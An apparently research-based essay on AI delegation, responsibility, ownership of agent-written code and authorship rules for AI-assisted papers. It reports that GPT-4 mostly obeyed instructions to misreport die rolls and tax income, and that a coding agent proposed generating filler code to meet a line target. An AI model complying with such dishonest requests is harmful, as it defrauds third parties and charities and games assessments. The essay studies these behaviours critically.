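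When the researchers showed the three sets of examples to a separate group of people, the most common prediction of how the program would behave was correct for each set. So a typical delegator who picked the set in which every report was a six probably knew what the program would do, even if they could deny it. By the knowledge condition for moral responsibility, that person is about as responsible as someone who typed in ten sixes.

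### Where the explanation falls short

Honesty had already fallen from 95 to 75 per cent among people who wrote explicit rules. The researchers had not expected this, and deniability cannot explain it, because these participants had to state each false number. Something else about delegating the reporting must have made cheating easier. People may have found it easier because they did not have to enter the lie themselves, though the experiment does not test this.

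The figure of 15 per cent also depends on how the study defined honesty. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so about 14 per cent of people choosing at random would have been classed as honest. The participants evidently did not choose at random, since between a third and a half of them cheated to the fullest extent, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a public summary of the study by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers themselves. Still, someone who moved the dial one step from full accuracy counted as a cheater, and a participant might reasonably think that an experimenter who offers a profit setting permits its use.

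About half of the participants delegated, whichever method of instruction they were offered. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more would delegate when the instructions could be vague, as we would expect if people sought out deniability. People seem to take advantage of a vague method when they have one, without being especially drawn to it.

The researchers asked participants afterwards how guilty and how responsible they felt, along with other questions about moral emotions, and found no clear way to interpret the answers. The experiments therefore show that some forms of delegation increase dishonest requests, but the idea that they do so by making people feel less responsible is still a hypothesis.

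### Asking a person to cheat

These experiments do not show that people cheat more when they delegate to machines than when they delegate to humans. To test this, Köbis and colleagues had 390 participants write two instructions on how to report die rolls, one for a person and one for a large language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, judging by the numbers participants said they expected. The instructions for the model did not ask for significantly more cheating than those for the person. Independent readers who did not know the intended recipients also saw no difference in dishonesty.

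A further study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then gave instructions on how much of it to declare, knowing that a 35 per cent tax would go to the Red Cross. Here they wanted the machine to declare slightly less than the human, an average of 82.9 per cent of their income compared with 85.0 per cent. Again, readers of the instructions could not see a difference.

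In the Max Planck summary, co-author Zoe Rahwan says that AI creates a "convenient moral distance" and can lead people to request things they would not do themselves or "potentially request from other humans". The claim about what people would not do themselves has good support, but the claim about what they would not request from other humans rests mainly on those two percentage points. Köbis and colleagues note that even a gap of that size would matter across a whole tax system.

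The written instructions also complicate the argument about vagueness. Free text allows delegators to be as vague as they like, yet requests for cheating were about as common as with explicit rules and far less common than with the dial. Perhaps writing even "get me as much as you can" makes people more aware of what they are asking for than turning a dial does. People usually instruct today's AI agents in writing, so the honesty rate of about 75 per cent with written instructions is a better guide to how they are used than the 15 per cent with the dial. The dial is closer to a product that lets a manager set a target and leaves the method to the software. Nobody in these experiments used a dial to instruct a human, so its effect may not be specific to machines.

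### Delegates who refuse

A human delegate can refuse an instruction to cheat. The researchers gave the written instructions to other participants and to GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, and offered the human delegates a bonus for reporting what the delegator wanted. When told to cheat fully, people complied 42 per cent of the time in the die-roll task and GPT-4 complied 93 per cent of the time. In the tax task, the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. The gap in the die-roll task remained when the researchers swapped the instructions, giving humans those meant for machines and vice versa.

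These rates describe models from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced, so they are not estimates for current agents. At the time, three other models also mostly complied. The most effective remedy was to end the user's own instruction with a sentence explicitly forbidding misreporting, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to add one.

Human refusals matter regardless of how current models behave. If over half of human delegates refuse a request to cheat, a dishonest delegator often fails, and at least one other person knows about the attempt. An obedient machine removes that obstacle. By Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, it also leaves the delegator with most of the responsibility, because the delegator's instruction almost entirely determines the result. Feier and colleagues' finding suggests that people might punish delegation to such a machine more leniently, even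 though these delegators have the most control over the outcome.

### Twenty-five cents and a paid volunteer

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the ten rolls. Such small stakes could bias the results in either direction. A larger reward might tempt more people to cheat, but a small one makes the lie seem trivial, especially when the money comes only from a research budget. The tax version partly addresses this second concern, because cheating took money from a charity that participants said they strongly supported. Köbis and colleagues also note that behaviour in die-roll tasks predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices. These findings make it more likely that the task measures dishonesty, but they do not show that a goal-setting dial would reduce honesty by 80 percentage points in a payroll office.

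Cheating in an office also has consequences that it lacked in the experiment. A clerk who tells an agent to inflate invoices risks losing his job, and the agent's records may preserve his instruction. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which could deter cheating.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers matched most of the samples to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity, so they were broader than Bartling and Fischbacher's Zurich students. But of the 993 people recruited online to write tax instructions, the researchers excluded 41 as probable bots and 257 for nonsensical instructions, mostly because they had misunderstood the task. The comparison of 82.9 and 85.0 per cent uses only the remaining 695, and such a small difference deserves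 caution when nearly a third of the original sample was excluded.

After trying all the options, 74 per cent of participants in both the written die-roll study and the tax study said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues suggest making this the default, but employees whose firms require them to use an agent do not have that choice.

### One permitted action

Felt responsibility is easier to isolate when the person has nothing to gain from a bad outcome. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each watched ten 40-second videos of flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the participant had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six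 actions available or greyed out all but four, two or one. In the first nine flights, it never greyed out the correct action.

On the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." Those with only one permitted action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and understood it less. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between two and six actions, so having some choice mattered more than having many.

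Participants who felt less responsible did not clearly hold the AI system or its developer more responsible. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly between the groups. The paper's abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI system, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, without making clear which gave the higher rating. Unlike the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study, participants rated each party separately, so one rating could fall without another rising. Feelings of responsibility need not add up to a fixed total, so an organisation could cause a harm for which everyone involved feels only slightly responsible.

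Restricting people to one action also produced the best decisions in the first nine flights. Leaving two or four actions instead of six did not significantly improve accuracy, so the only restriction that made the drone safer was the one that reduced felt responsibility. With one action left, the overseer could do almost nothing except approve it. Participants could reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejection could not resolve the situation.

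Faas and colleagues caution that their participants were not trained overseers and that nothing real was at stake. They conclude that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. But nobody in any group could have prevented the crash on the final flight, so by the yardstick for reviewers they all lacked the power to change the outcome. Those with several buttons to choose from still felt more responsible than those with one. The nine earlier flights, in which their choices did matter, may have influenced their answers. But if the appearance of choice has this effect, a firm could make its reviewers feel responsible by adding options to an approval screen that do nothing to prevent a bad outcome. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

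## Students who built software with coding agents: who feels the work is theirs

In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) asked students in an elective course at a Latin American university whether the programs they handed in felt like their own. The course required students to use AI agents, which did most of the programming.

### A hundred thousand lines in a week

Eighteen pairs of students each had one week to build and publish an application with at least 100,000 lines of code, for 30 per cent of the grade. Nobody could have written that much by hand in a week. To keep students in control, the course taught spec-driven development, in which the human is supposed to write a specification of what to build and how to check that it works, and the agent then writes code to match.

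Students mostly did not write the specifications themselves. They had to label each commit (a saved set of changes) with the name of the agent that produced it, and by these labels agents added 69 per cent of the 277 specifications. Students labelled only three as handwritten. The other 30 per cent had no label, and agents wrote at least some of those too. One student's entire request was "you can write the spec". This did not break the rules, which required specifications before the code but did not require students to write them.

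Of the 36 students, 33 answered a survey. The median student claimed half of the project's ideas but only a fifth of its code, and had read 30 per cent of the generated code before committing it.

| What students reported | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|
| The code is truly theirs | 27% |
| The specification is truly theirs | 33% |
| The code reflects their own ideas | 52% |
| They would put the project in their portfolio | 52% |
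| They feel responsible for the code's defects | 52% |
| They could not modify the code without the agent | 55% |
| They do not know where each feature is in the code | 61% |

The share of students who could not explain "any part" of the code to a colleague was also 58 per cent, but the wording is ambiguous. The figure may include students who could explain some parts but not others.

### Owning the ideas

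One student wrote, "I was the engineer of the construction, and the AI was the bricklayer." Many other students described a similar division of labour. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers who had tried AI co-writing tools and distinguished ownership based on style, concept and effort. The students mainly claimed ownership based on concept, as did the product teams in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), who attributed ownership to whoever defined the intent and guided the process.

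A student's claim to the ideas is hard to check when an agent also wrote the document meant to record them. One student claimed 70 per cent of the ideas and none of the code, and had not read any of the code. An agent had committed every specification in that project. The ideas could still have been the student's, since people can dictate a plan without typing it up. But the prompts that Pinto and colleagues recovered had a median length of 15 words, and 13 per cent had three words or fewer, such as "continue". Fifteen words can convey an idea for an application, but not many of the decisions needed to build it. The set of recovered prompts is incomplete, so some students may have given fuller instructions elsewhere.

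Students who had read more of the generated code felt more ownership of it, with a correlation of 0.43. Confidence in their own programming correlated more strongly with ownership, at 0.57. Reading may not be what creates the feeling, because confident programmers probably find it easier both to read unfamiliar code and to regard it as their own. People may also read more carefully when they already feel that the code is theirs.

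The agents' recorded share of the work was not significantly related to how much ownership students felt, but this is weak evidence that the share does not matter. Both members of a pair were given the same figure, and almost every team had delegated most of its code, so the shares varied little. Comparing the two members of each pair avoids this problem. In 10 of 14 pairs, the student who had made more of the commits felt more ownership, which was only just statistically significant. That student did not report knowing the code significantly better. Directing an agent may make people feel that the work is theirs without helping them understand it.

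### Could the students answer for the code?

Seventeen students, about half, felt responsible for defects, but six of them could not have modified the code without the agent. Only 36 per cent of the class believed they could judge whether generated code was correct. The median student spent eight hours on the assignment, and the median application had 11,115 lines. Reading that much code in eight hours would mean reading 23 lines a minute and doing nothing else. By the standard for reviewers, many of these students had accepted work for which they could be accountable only formally.

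That excuse does not apply to the three teams that reached the target, all of which padded their projects with code that the application never used. One student asked an agent how to reach 100,000 lines, and it suggested generating them automatically. Without the generator and its output, that project had 742 lines. In another team, the agent warned that adding numbered files to reach the target would be "artificial inflation". The team committed such files a day later. It also rewrote its project history to include backdated specifications, three of them dated before the project existed. The agents made cheating easy, but the students decided to submit the padding, and they did not need to understand complicated code to know what they were doing.

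The students had chosen a course on AI, answered the survey for their own instructor, and worked towards an unusual target that several blamed for their lack of review. The survey also had no comparison group working without agents, so it cannot show how much using agents reduced the students' sense of ownership.

### With ChatGPT and without it

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) compared students who could use ChatGPT with students who could use only Google, with its AI features turned off. The computer science students, at an Australian university, had 30 minutes to complete three short programming tasks. The analysis covers 29 students in the ChatGPT group and 26 in the Google group. ChatGPT is a chat assistant, so students still had to put its answers into their programs themselves.

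| | ChatGPT | Google only |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Score on a recall quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Score on the same quiz two days later | 39% | 52% |
| Share of the code students called their own | 45% | 81% |
| Psychological ownership, on a five-point scale | 2.92 | 4.30 |

Two days later, 12 of the 29 ChatGPT users could not recall a single line they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others. The ChatGPT group had also finished faster, in about 16 minutes on average compared with 24. They may have remembered less because they spent less time with the code or because they thought less about it while working on it, but the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

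The average of 45 per cent probably combines different answers from two kinds of user. Fifteen students pasted the task into ChatGPT and accepted its solution, while 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Bergh and colleagues did not compare the two groups' answers, but the standard deviation among all ChatGPT users was 39 points, not far below the 50 that would result if everyone had answered either 0 or 100. Students' sense of ownership may depend less on whether they have access to an AI system than on whether it writes the first version.

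### Claiming work that does not feel like one's own

A person can put their name to work without feeling that it is theirs. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of this, with 30 and 96 participants. People wrote postcards themselves, or edited or chose ones that an AI system had written, and then signed them. They did not consider themselves the owners or authors of the AI-generated text, but they did not publicly name the AI as an author either.

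The gap between feeling that a text is yours and declaring yourself its author may have more to do with how people treat signing their name than with AI. When participants thought the ghostwriter was human, they were more willing to say that the ghostwriter owned the text, but the gap was even wider. Similarly, four of the students who used coding agents said they would put a project in their portfolio although they did not feel that the code was theirs.

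In Bergh and colleagues' study, 27 of the 29 students with ChatGPT said they would credit it in some way, 11 of them as a co-author or the main author. The researchers present their results as consistent with a reluctance to credit AI, but these answers seem to contradict that. Perhaps people are more willing to give credit in a confidential survey than in work they sign and send. Authorship rules, which differ between fields, may also require a disclosure that neither measure captures.

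### What takes ownership away, and what restores it

The standard theory is that people come to feel something is theirs through control over it, knowledge of it and investment in it. Rose, Coors and Weinmann (2026), in *Delegated Minds*, add how well it fits a person's sense of self as a fourth source. They had 138 people complete a writing task manually or with a GPT-based assistant, and using the assistant reduced all four.

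Joshi and Vogel (2024), in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, varied the writer's contribution more precisely. Thirty-one people produced stories of 150 to 200 words, either by writing AI prompts of different lengths or by writing the whole story themselves. The table gives averages, with mental demand and ownership rated on seven-point scales.

| What the participant wrote | Words written | Mental demand | Ownership |
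|---|---|---|---|
| A three-word prompt | 3 | 1.61 | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 67 | 2.68 | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 160 | 3.90 | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 171 | 4.10 | 6.29 |

The last two rows are the most informative. People who wrote the longest prompts typed nearly as many words as those who wrote the story and found it about as demanding, but their sense of ownership was 1.7 points lower. Since both groups put in similar effort, the difference most likely comes from control over the wording, because participants could submit their prompt only once and could not revise the result. In a further experiment with even longer prompts, ownership levelled off.

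In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2026), the same researchers made short prompts inconvenient to submit. Anyone who typed fewer than 150 words had to hold down a button for up to a minute or, in another version, move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The median prompt grew from 15 words to 35 with the button and 49 with the slider. The median ownership score rose from 28 out of 100 to 41 with the button and 48 with the slider. Participants always used the ordinary version first, so practice may explain part of the rise.

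One participant reported a "slightly deeper connection" to the story after having to work for it, even though moving a slider adds nothing to a story. When the researchers gave a new group AI suggestions for expanding their prompts, the median prompt in the button and slider versions reached at least 150 words, but ownership was not significantly higher than without them. Mental demand predicted ownership better than prompt length did. Like the pseudo-choices in the drone experiment, an inconvenient button could make people feel more ownership without giving them any more say over the outcome.

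The order of work also matters. In *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing* (2024), people felt less ownership of an essay, and less pride in it, when the AI was the main writer than when they were. *PeerPen* (2026) tested an assistant for people offering mental health support online. One participant felt most secure in their ownership when they wrote a reply first and the AI improved it. Another, who had mostly tidied up the AI's text, thought the reverse would have been better. Their comments suggest this may be because an editor controls the final wording but has missed the thinking that went into the draft. Pinto and colleagues also cite *From Planning to Revision*, a 2026 study by Gero and colleagues, as evidence that ownership falls most when AI does the drafting.

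People want to keep different parts of a task for themselves depending on the kind of work. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) found that writers cared most about ideas and planning when the purpose was to explain something, and about drafting and revision when style and voice mattered. This may be why some students were content to own the idea of an application while an agent wrote its code.

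In the study by Zhang and colleagues, matching the AI's style to the writer's partly restored writers' sense of ownership. It also led them to accept more of the AI's text, by about five percentage points, so they felt more ownership while contributing a smaller share of the words. Draxler and colleagues found that personalisation did not change the ghostwriter effect, so people may still put their names to text they don't feel they own, even when it sounds like them.

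### Does lower ownership make people less careful?

If people take better care of work that feels like theirs, employers and teachers have a practical reason to worry about ownership. The closest support comes from Rose and colleagues, who found that people who used the assistant felt less responsible, and that their lower sense of ownership statistically accounted for the whole drop. But the experiment varied whether people used the assistant, not how much ownership they felt, so something else the assistant changed could have lowered both ownership and responsibility.

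Programmers seem to distinguish more sharply between feeling that the work is theirs and feeling responsible for it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) summarises a study of 30 people, *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026), in which participants felt less possession of the code as the AI contributed more, but their willingness to be accountable for working systems stayed fairly stable. The students with coding agents also reported feeling responsible for defects about twice as often as feeling that the code was truly theirs.

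Part of the disagreement may come from the word "responsible". Camargo imagines a developer who approves a change without noticing that the model has written a division by zero, which later stops a student from enrolling at a university. The developer did not write the faulty expression but may still have had a duty to catch it. People can therefore deny responsibility for writing an error while accepting responsibility for catching it. Some questionnaires make this distinction harder to see. Joshi and Vogel's measure of ownership includes a question about responsibility, as does the one used by Zhang and colleagues, so ownership and responsibility are partly correlated by definition in both studies.

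People can also feel responsible for work without being careful with it. Zhang and colleagues recorded both what writers did and how they felt. Writers made fewer edits when they had AI help, which could mean that they were less careful or that the text needed less work. Comparing personalised with ordinary suggestions is more useful because the tasks were the same. Personalisation raised writers' sense of ownership without significantly changing the number of edits or the rated quality of the writing. The increase was modest and edit counts are a crude measure of care, but this result doesn't support the idea that more ownership makes people check more.

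The claim that people take less care because work feels less like theirs is still an assumption. A direct test would give two groups the same agent and task, increase the sense of ownership in only one group, and count how many planted errors each group caught. This test would be especially useful for a data analysis or professional report, where a wrong figure can look as polished as a correct one. The closest task in these experiments was a project proposal of at least 200 words, written for a study rather than a client.

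## Who is named as author when an agent did the work

A scientific paper has to name its authors. The main bodies that set publishing standards agree that only humans may be named, even when an agent chose the analysis, ran it and wrote the text.

### Why journals refuse AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations are a standard for medical journals, added a section on AI to them in January 2026 (ICMJE, 2026). *Use of AI by Authors* states that journals should not list chatbots or other AI tools as authors because these "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, takes the same position in a statement first published in February 2023 (COPE, 2023). It adds that an AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict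 of interest or manage a copyright agreement. COPE holds human authors "fully responsible" for the whole manuscript, including any part that a tool produced.

Both rules depend on a view of what authorship is for. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four criteria, and an author must meet all of them:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to its data or analysis
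- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically
- approving the final version
- agreeing to be accountable for all of it, so that questions about its accuracy are properly investigated and resolved

An agent that proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiment and writes the text has arguably done enough to earn credit under the first two authorship criteria. It cannot meet the fourth, accountability, because a journal cannot require it to answer for the work or penalize it for a mistake. A human must therefore take on the accountability and also the credit, because a byline does not separate the two.

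That last step is the weak one, because someone who typed a request and approved the result may not have contributed enough to meet the first criterion. ICMJE also says that general supervision of a research group does not by itself make anyone an author. Read literally, the criteria leave such a paper with no author. ICMJE separately makes humans responsible for anything submitted with AI's help, but being responsible for a paper doesn't mean that they deserve credit for its findings.

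The criteria also rely on trust between co-authors, which agents disrupt. ICMJE expects authors to know which colleague is responsible for which part of the work and to have confidence in that colleague's integrity. A biologist who cannot check a statistician's model can at least refer questions about it to the statistician, who will have to defend it. If an agent built the model, the biologist has nobody to refer those questions to.

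Copyright law also requires a human author, but the requirement determines whether anyone can own a work, not who must answer for its content. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register an image, listing his AI system as the sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. A paper could therefore contain text that nobody owns and still have a human author who must retract it if it is wrong.

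### A conference that required AI authors

In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference that required AI agents to be the primary authors and allowed human co-authors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes it as the first venue to require AI authorship. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025), the organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, report that they received 253 complete submissions and accepted 48, all with an AI model as first author.

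Submitters had to estimate how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the paper. They put the AI's share at 95 per cent or more at every stage in 23.3 per cent of submissions, but in only 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. The organisers take the drop to mean that better work tended to involve more human effort, which is plausible, though the estimates came from the submitters themselves. *The Denario project* (2025), a paper about a research system that produced one of the accepted papers, says that only five of the accepted papers, or about 10 per cent, were fully AI-generated.

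The organisers also checked whether the cited works existed, using software that searched the web for every reference and flagged any without a match. Only 111 submissions, about 44 per cent, had no flagged references. Nobody seems to have confirmed all the flags by hand, so some were probably false alarms. But several submitters mentioned the problem themselves, and one wrote that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related".

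A human who did little of the work on such a paper could still easily answer for its references. Looking up 40 references at two minutes each takes 80 minutes and no special expertise, and the submitter can then correct the list or hold the paper back. But submitters to Agents4Science faced little consequence when the software flagged references. The organisers posted a public notice of concern beside the submission.

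Taking responsibility for the analysis is harder. A person who cannot tell whether the agent chose a suitable statistical test can promise to investigate complaints, and that promise may satisfy ICMJE's fourth criterion. But by the standard for reviewers, their accountability is only formal, because they lacked the knowledge to catch an unsuitable test before publication.

Researchers can understand a study even when an agent did most of the work. The Denario researchers could evidently judge what they had left to a machine. They point out that their accepted paper used a very limited dataset and only five training passes, and that it would need a reliable scaling analysis before it could go to a journal. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a more conventional arrangement, in which agents automated parts of a study on training neural networks and humans then verified and edited the manuscript.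 ALIFE 2026, an artificial-life conference, accepted it as a talk after peer review. The human authors say they "remain responsible for its methods, claims, authorship, and disclosure", which is more than a formality if they checked the work as thoroughly as they report.

### Penalties for invented references

Invented references have become more common beyond experimental conferences. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports two studies by a Columbia University team. In the first seven weeks of 2026, one in 277 papers in PubMed, a database of medical and life-science research, contained fabricated references, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. In a separate sample of 500,000 scientific, engineering and computer science papers, the rate rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026.

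Machine-learning conferences differed widely in how severely they responded. Fortune (2026) reported that after NeurIPS 2025, GPTZero, a startup that sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined more than 4,000 accepted papers and found invented citations in at least 53. At least three reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero says the conference's policy treated such citations as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance. The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) interprets the NeurIPS board's response as uncertainty about what to do with the papers. One co-author, Cho Kyung-hyun of New York University, apologised publicly.

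ICLR 2026, another large conference, rejected every submission with a confirmed invented reference. Its detection software produced many false alarms, including for real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. ICLR says that at least three people therefore reviewed each flagged submission and that authors could appeal. The conference rejected 779 submissions for all procedural and content violations combined, but gave no separate figure for invented references.

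The Association for Computational Linguistics acted later in the process, when its penalty harmed authors more. During final checks for its 2026 conference, organisers found over 100 accepted papers that cited non-existent works. ACL rejected them all, while acknowledging that some authors had already made travel plans. It later decided that the papers would have to go through normal resubmission. The organisers considered it irrelevant whether a person or a language model had made up the citation, which is the right approach if the fault is submitting a reference that nobody has looked up.

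In May 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review, announced that it would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. Examples included invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, said that after the ban authors would have to get papers accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting them. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later said that this requirement applies in some cases and typically ends after three papers, according to CERN Courier (2026). The Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), citing *Nature*, reports that arXiv barred a group of authors in May over invented references.

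Dietterich argued that evidence of unchecked output means "we can't trust anything in the paper". An invented reference is good evidence of carelessness, because references are easy to check, but it is weaker evidence that the results are false. A clean bibliography also doesn't show that anyone checked the analysis, since an agent that can search a database may supply 40 real references alongside a worthless experiment. Looking for invented references will therefore catch fewer careless authors as the tools improve.

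### Who should pay when several people signed?

According to Research Information, arXiv's rule is that "each author takes full responsibility for all its contents", however they were produced. It therefore normally holds all co-authors jointly responsible. This is fair to someone who received the final version and had time to check the references, but it would be unfair to someone whose name was added by a stranger. Sigurðsson says joint responsibility applies only to people who agreed to be listed. If a member of a collaboration of thousands submits a faulty paper, arXiv will leave the main sanction to the collaboration and may suspend the submitter, but it will not suspend everyone.

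Joint penalties can punish co-authors for a colleague's conduct outside the paper they wrote together. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML 2026 required some authors to review other people's submissions and found that 398 of these reviewers had broken its rules on using language models. The conference rejected 497 papers associated with them. Any co-author of those papers lost a submission because of a confidential review they may never have seen and had no chance to check comparable to the chance they have to check a shared bibliography.

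Individual penalties can be heavier. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that a researcher received a three-year publishing ban after errors were found in 17 of the roughly 40 references in a government-funded study of China's space industry. All these sanctions fall on researchers because conferences and journals have no authority over a company whose model generates a false reference.

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each author to two submissions a month. According to the Russian outlet The Insider, arXiv said that AI tools had removed the practical limit on how many papers one person could prepare. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and about 300 volunteers screen them. The cap indirectly addresses whether authors have time to check what they sign. But a joint paper counts only against the person who uploads it, so co-authors can take turns,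 as Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland pointed out. Submissions rose again in October, to 42,000, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### What authors must declare

Publishers also require authors to disclose their use of AI, because checking references does not show readers what else an agent did. Under ICMJE's rules, authors must disclose it in both the cover letter and the paper. They should report help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection, analysis or figures in the methods section. Under ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, they should also name the tool and its purpose. Failing to disclose may count as misconduct.

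Other rules go further. ICLR said it would reject papers that did not disclose extensive use of language models. For its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, NeurIPS required humans to write most of the text and attest that they had. The medical publisher JAMA now forbids authors to use AI to generate references, even if they disclose it, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026).

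Few authors disclose using AI. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), on the blog Awesome Capital, cites two research letters which found that between 3.3 and 5.7 per cent of submissions to JAMA Network and BMJ journals disclosed it. The blog says these figures are likely underreported. At the JAMA journals, the most common declared use was correcting or refining language, at 68 per cent. Some authors may not disclose AI use because they do not think polishing a sentence counts. But Bianchi and colleagues say that researchers often hide how they use AI. At their own conference, which required AI authorship, people by contrast readily reported that AI had done nearly all the work.

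### The cost of being candid

Authors have reason to expect that disclosing AI use will reduce trust in them. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which participants judged people or organisations, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not. Disclosure reduced trust whether it was voluntary or compulsory, and changing its wording did not remove the effect. Trust fell even further when someone else exposed the AI use.

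In sixteen experiments with more than 27,000 participants, Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*) found that people also rated creative writing about 6 per cent lower on average when told that AI had produced it. Neither set of experiments tested how journal editors treat a paper that discloses AI use, and an editor who expects most authors to use AI might be more forgiving. Still, the findings suggest why people sign AI-written text without crediting the AI, as they did in the ghostwriter experiments.

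The publishing rules therefore require a disclosure that reduces trust in the authors who make it. Suppose an author cares only about reputation and would lose twice as much trust through exposure as through disclosure. Staying silent is then the better choice if the chance of exposure is below one-half. That chance is probably low for well-checked text, since ICLR itself says that the accuracy of AI-text detectors is "far from perfect", but invented references raise it sharply. Authors who check an agent's work carefully and don't disclose its use are likely to fare best, ahead of equally careful authors who do.

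Tougher penalties for not disclosing AI use would help only if publishers could detect undisclosed use. Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but thought it might be impossible to police at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Publishers could instead make disclosure more useful. Bianchi and colleagues recommend that journals adopt a detailed checklist like theirs, covering each stage of the research. Theirs records how much of the analysis AI performed, but not whether a human reran it. Asking authors which results and references they had checked, and how, might not spare them the loss of trust, but it would give editors something specific to hold them to.

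## Checking after a machine: whether people try less hard

Holding people responsible for an agent's work protects others only if those people check the work. Someone who checks a machine's work may look less carefully than someone who does the whole job. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested this with pictures of circuit boards.

### Five missed defects

The results cover 42 students in Berlin, who each spent about 90 minutes searching the same 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image stayed blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of a board a student looked at and for how long. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects, and had to find any that the robot had missed.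 The researchers had actually chosen the marks in advance, and the robot did not inspect the boards.

The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the images, so students checking them had nothing to correct until the last quarter, when the robot missed 5 of the 24 defects. Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of these five, compared with 3.30 for students checking after the robot.

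Both groups uncovered roughly 90 per cent of each board and spent about the same time on it. They also generally agreed, to a similar degree, that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task. The students who let more defects through did not report feeling significantly less responsible.

The experiment was small and the result is only just significant. If the robot made no difference, the chance of a drop at least this large would be about 3 per cent, or about 7 per cent for a gap at least this large in either direction. The researchers had predicted a drop, so the lower figure is defensible.

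The robot still helped. Students working alone found about 80 per cent of defects, or roughly 19 of the 24 in a block. In the last block, the robot marked 19 and the students checking after it found another 3.3, for a total of about 22 if they left the robot's correct marks in place. If they had been as alert as the students working alone, the total would have been about 23.

### Loafing, trust and tiredness

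Cymek and colleagues think the gap may reflect social loafing, which means putting in less effort because someone or something else shares the task. A person's own effort seems to add little when a partner already finds nearly everything, and a joint result may not show who was careless. The researchers expected students with the robot to search faster and uncover less of each board, but neither happened. They therefore suggest that the students kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what they uncovered, although the study did not measure attention directly.

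Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could produce the same result. It depends on how much people trust the machine, and it can affect someone who is solely responsible for a decision and has good reason to try hard. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a brief from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, however experienced they were.

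Tiredness is a less likely explanation for the circuit-board result, because both groups did the same long task. But the experiment cannot separate loafing from automation bias, since a student who trusted the robot and one who left the work to it would both overlook an unmarked scratch. The red marks may also have drawn students' eyes away from the rest of the board.

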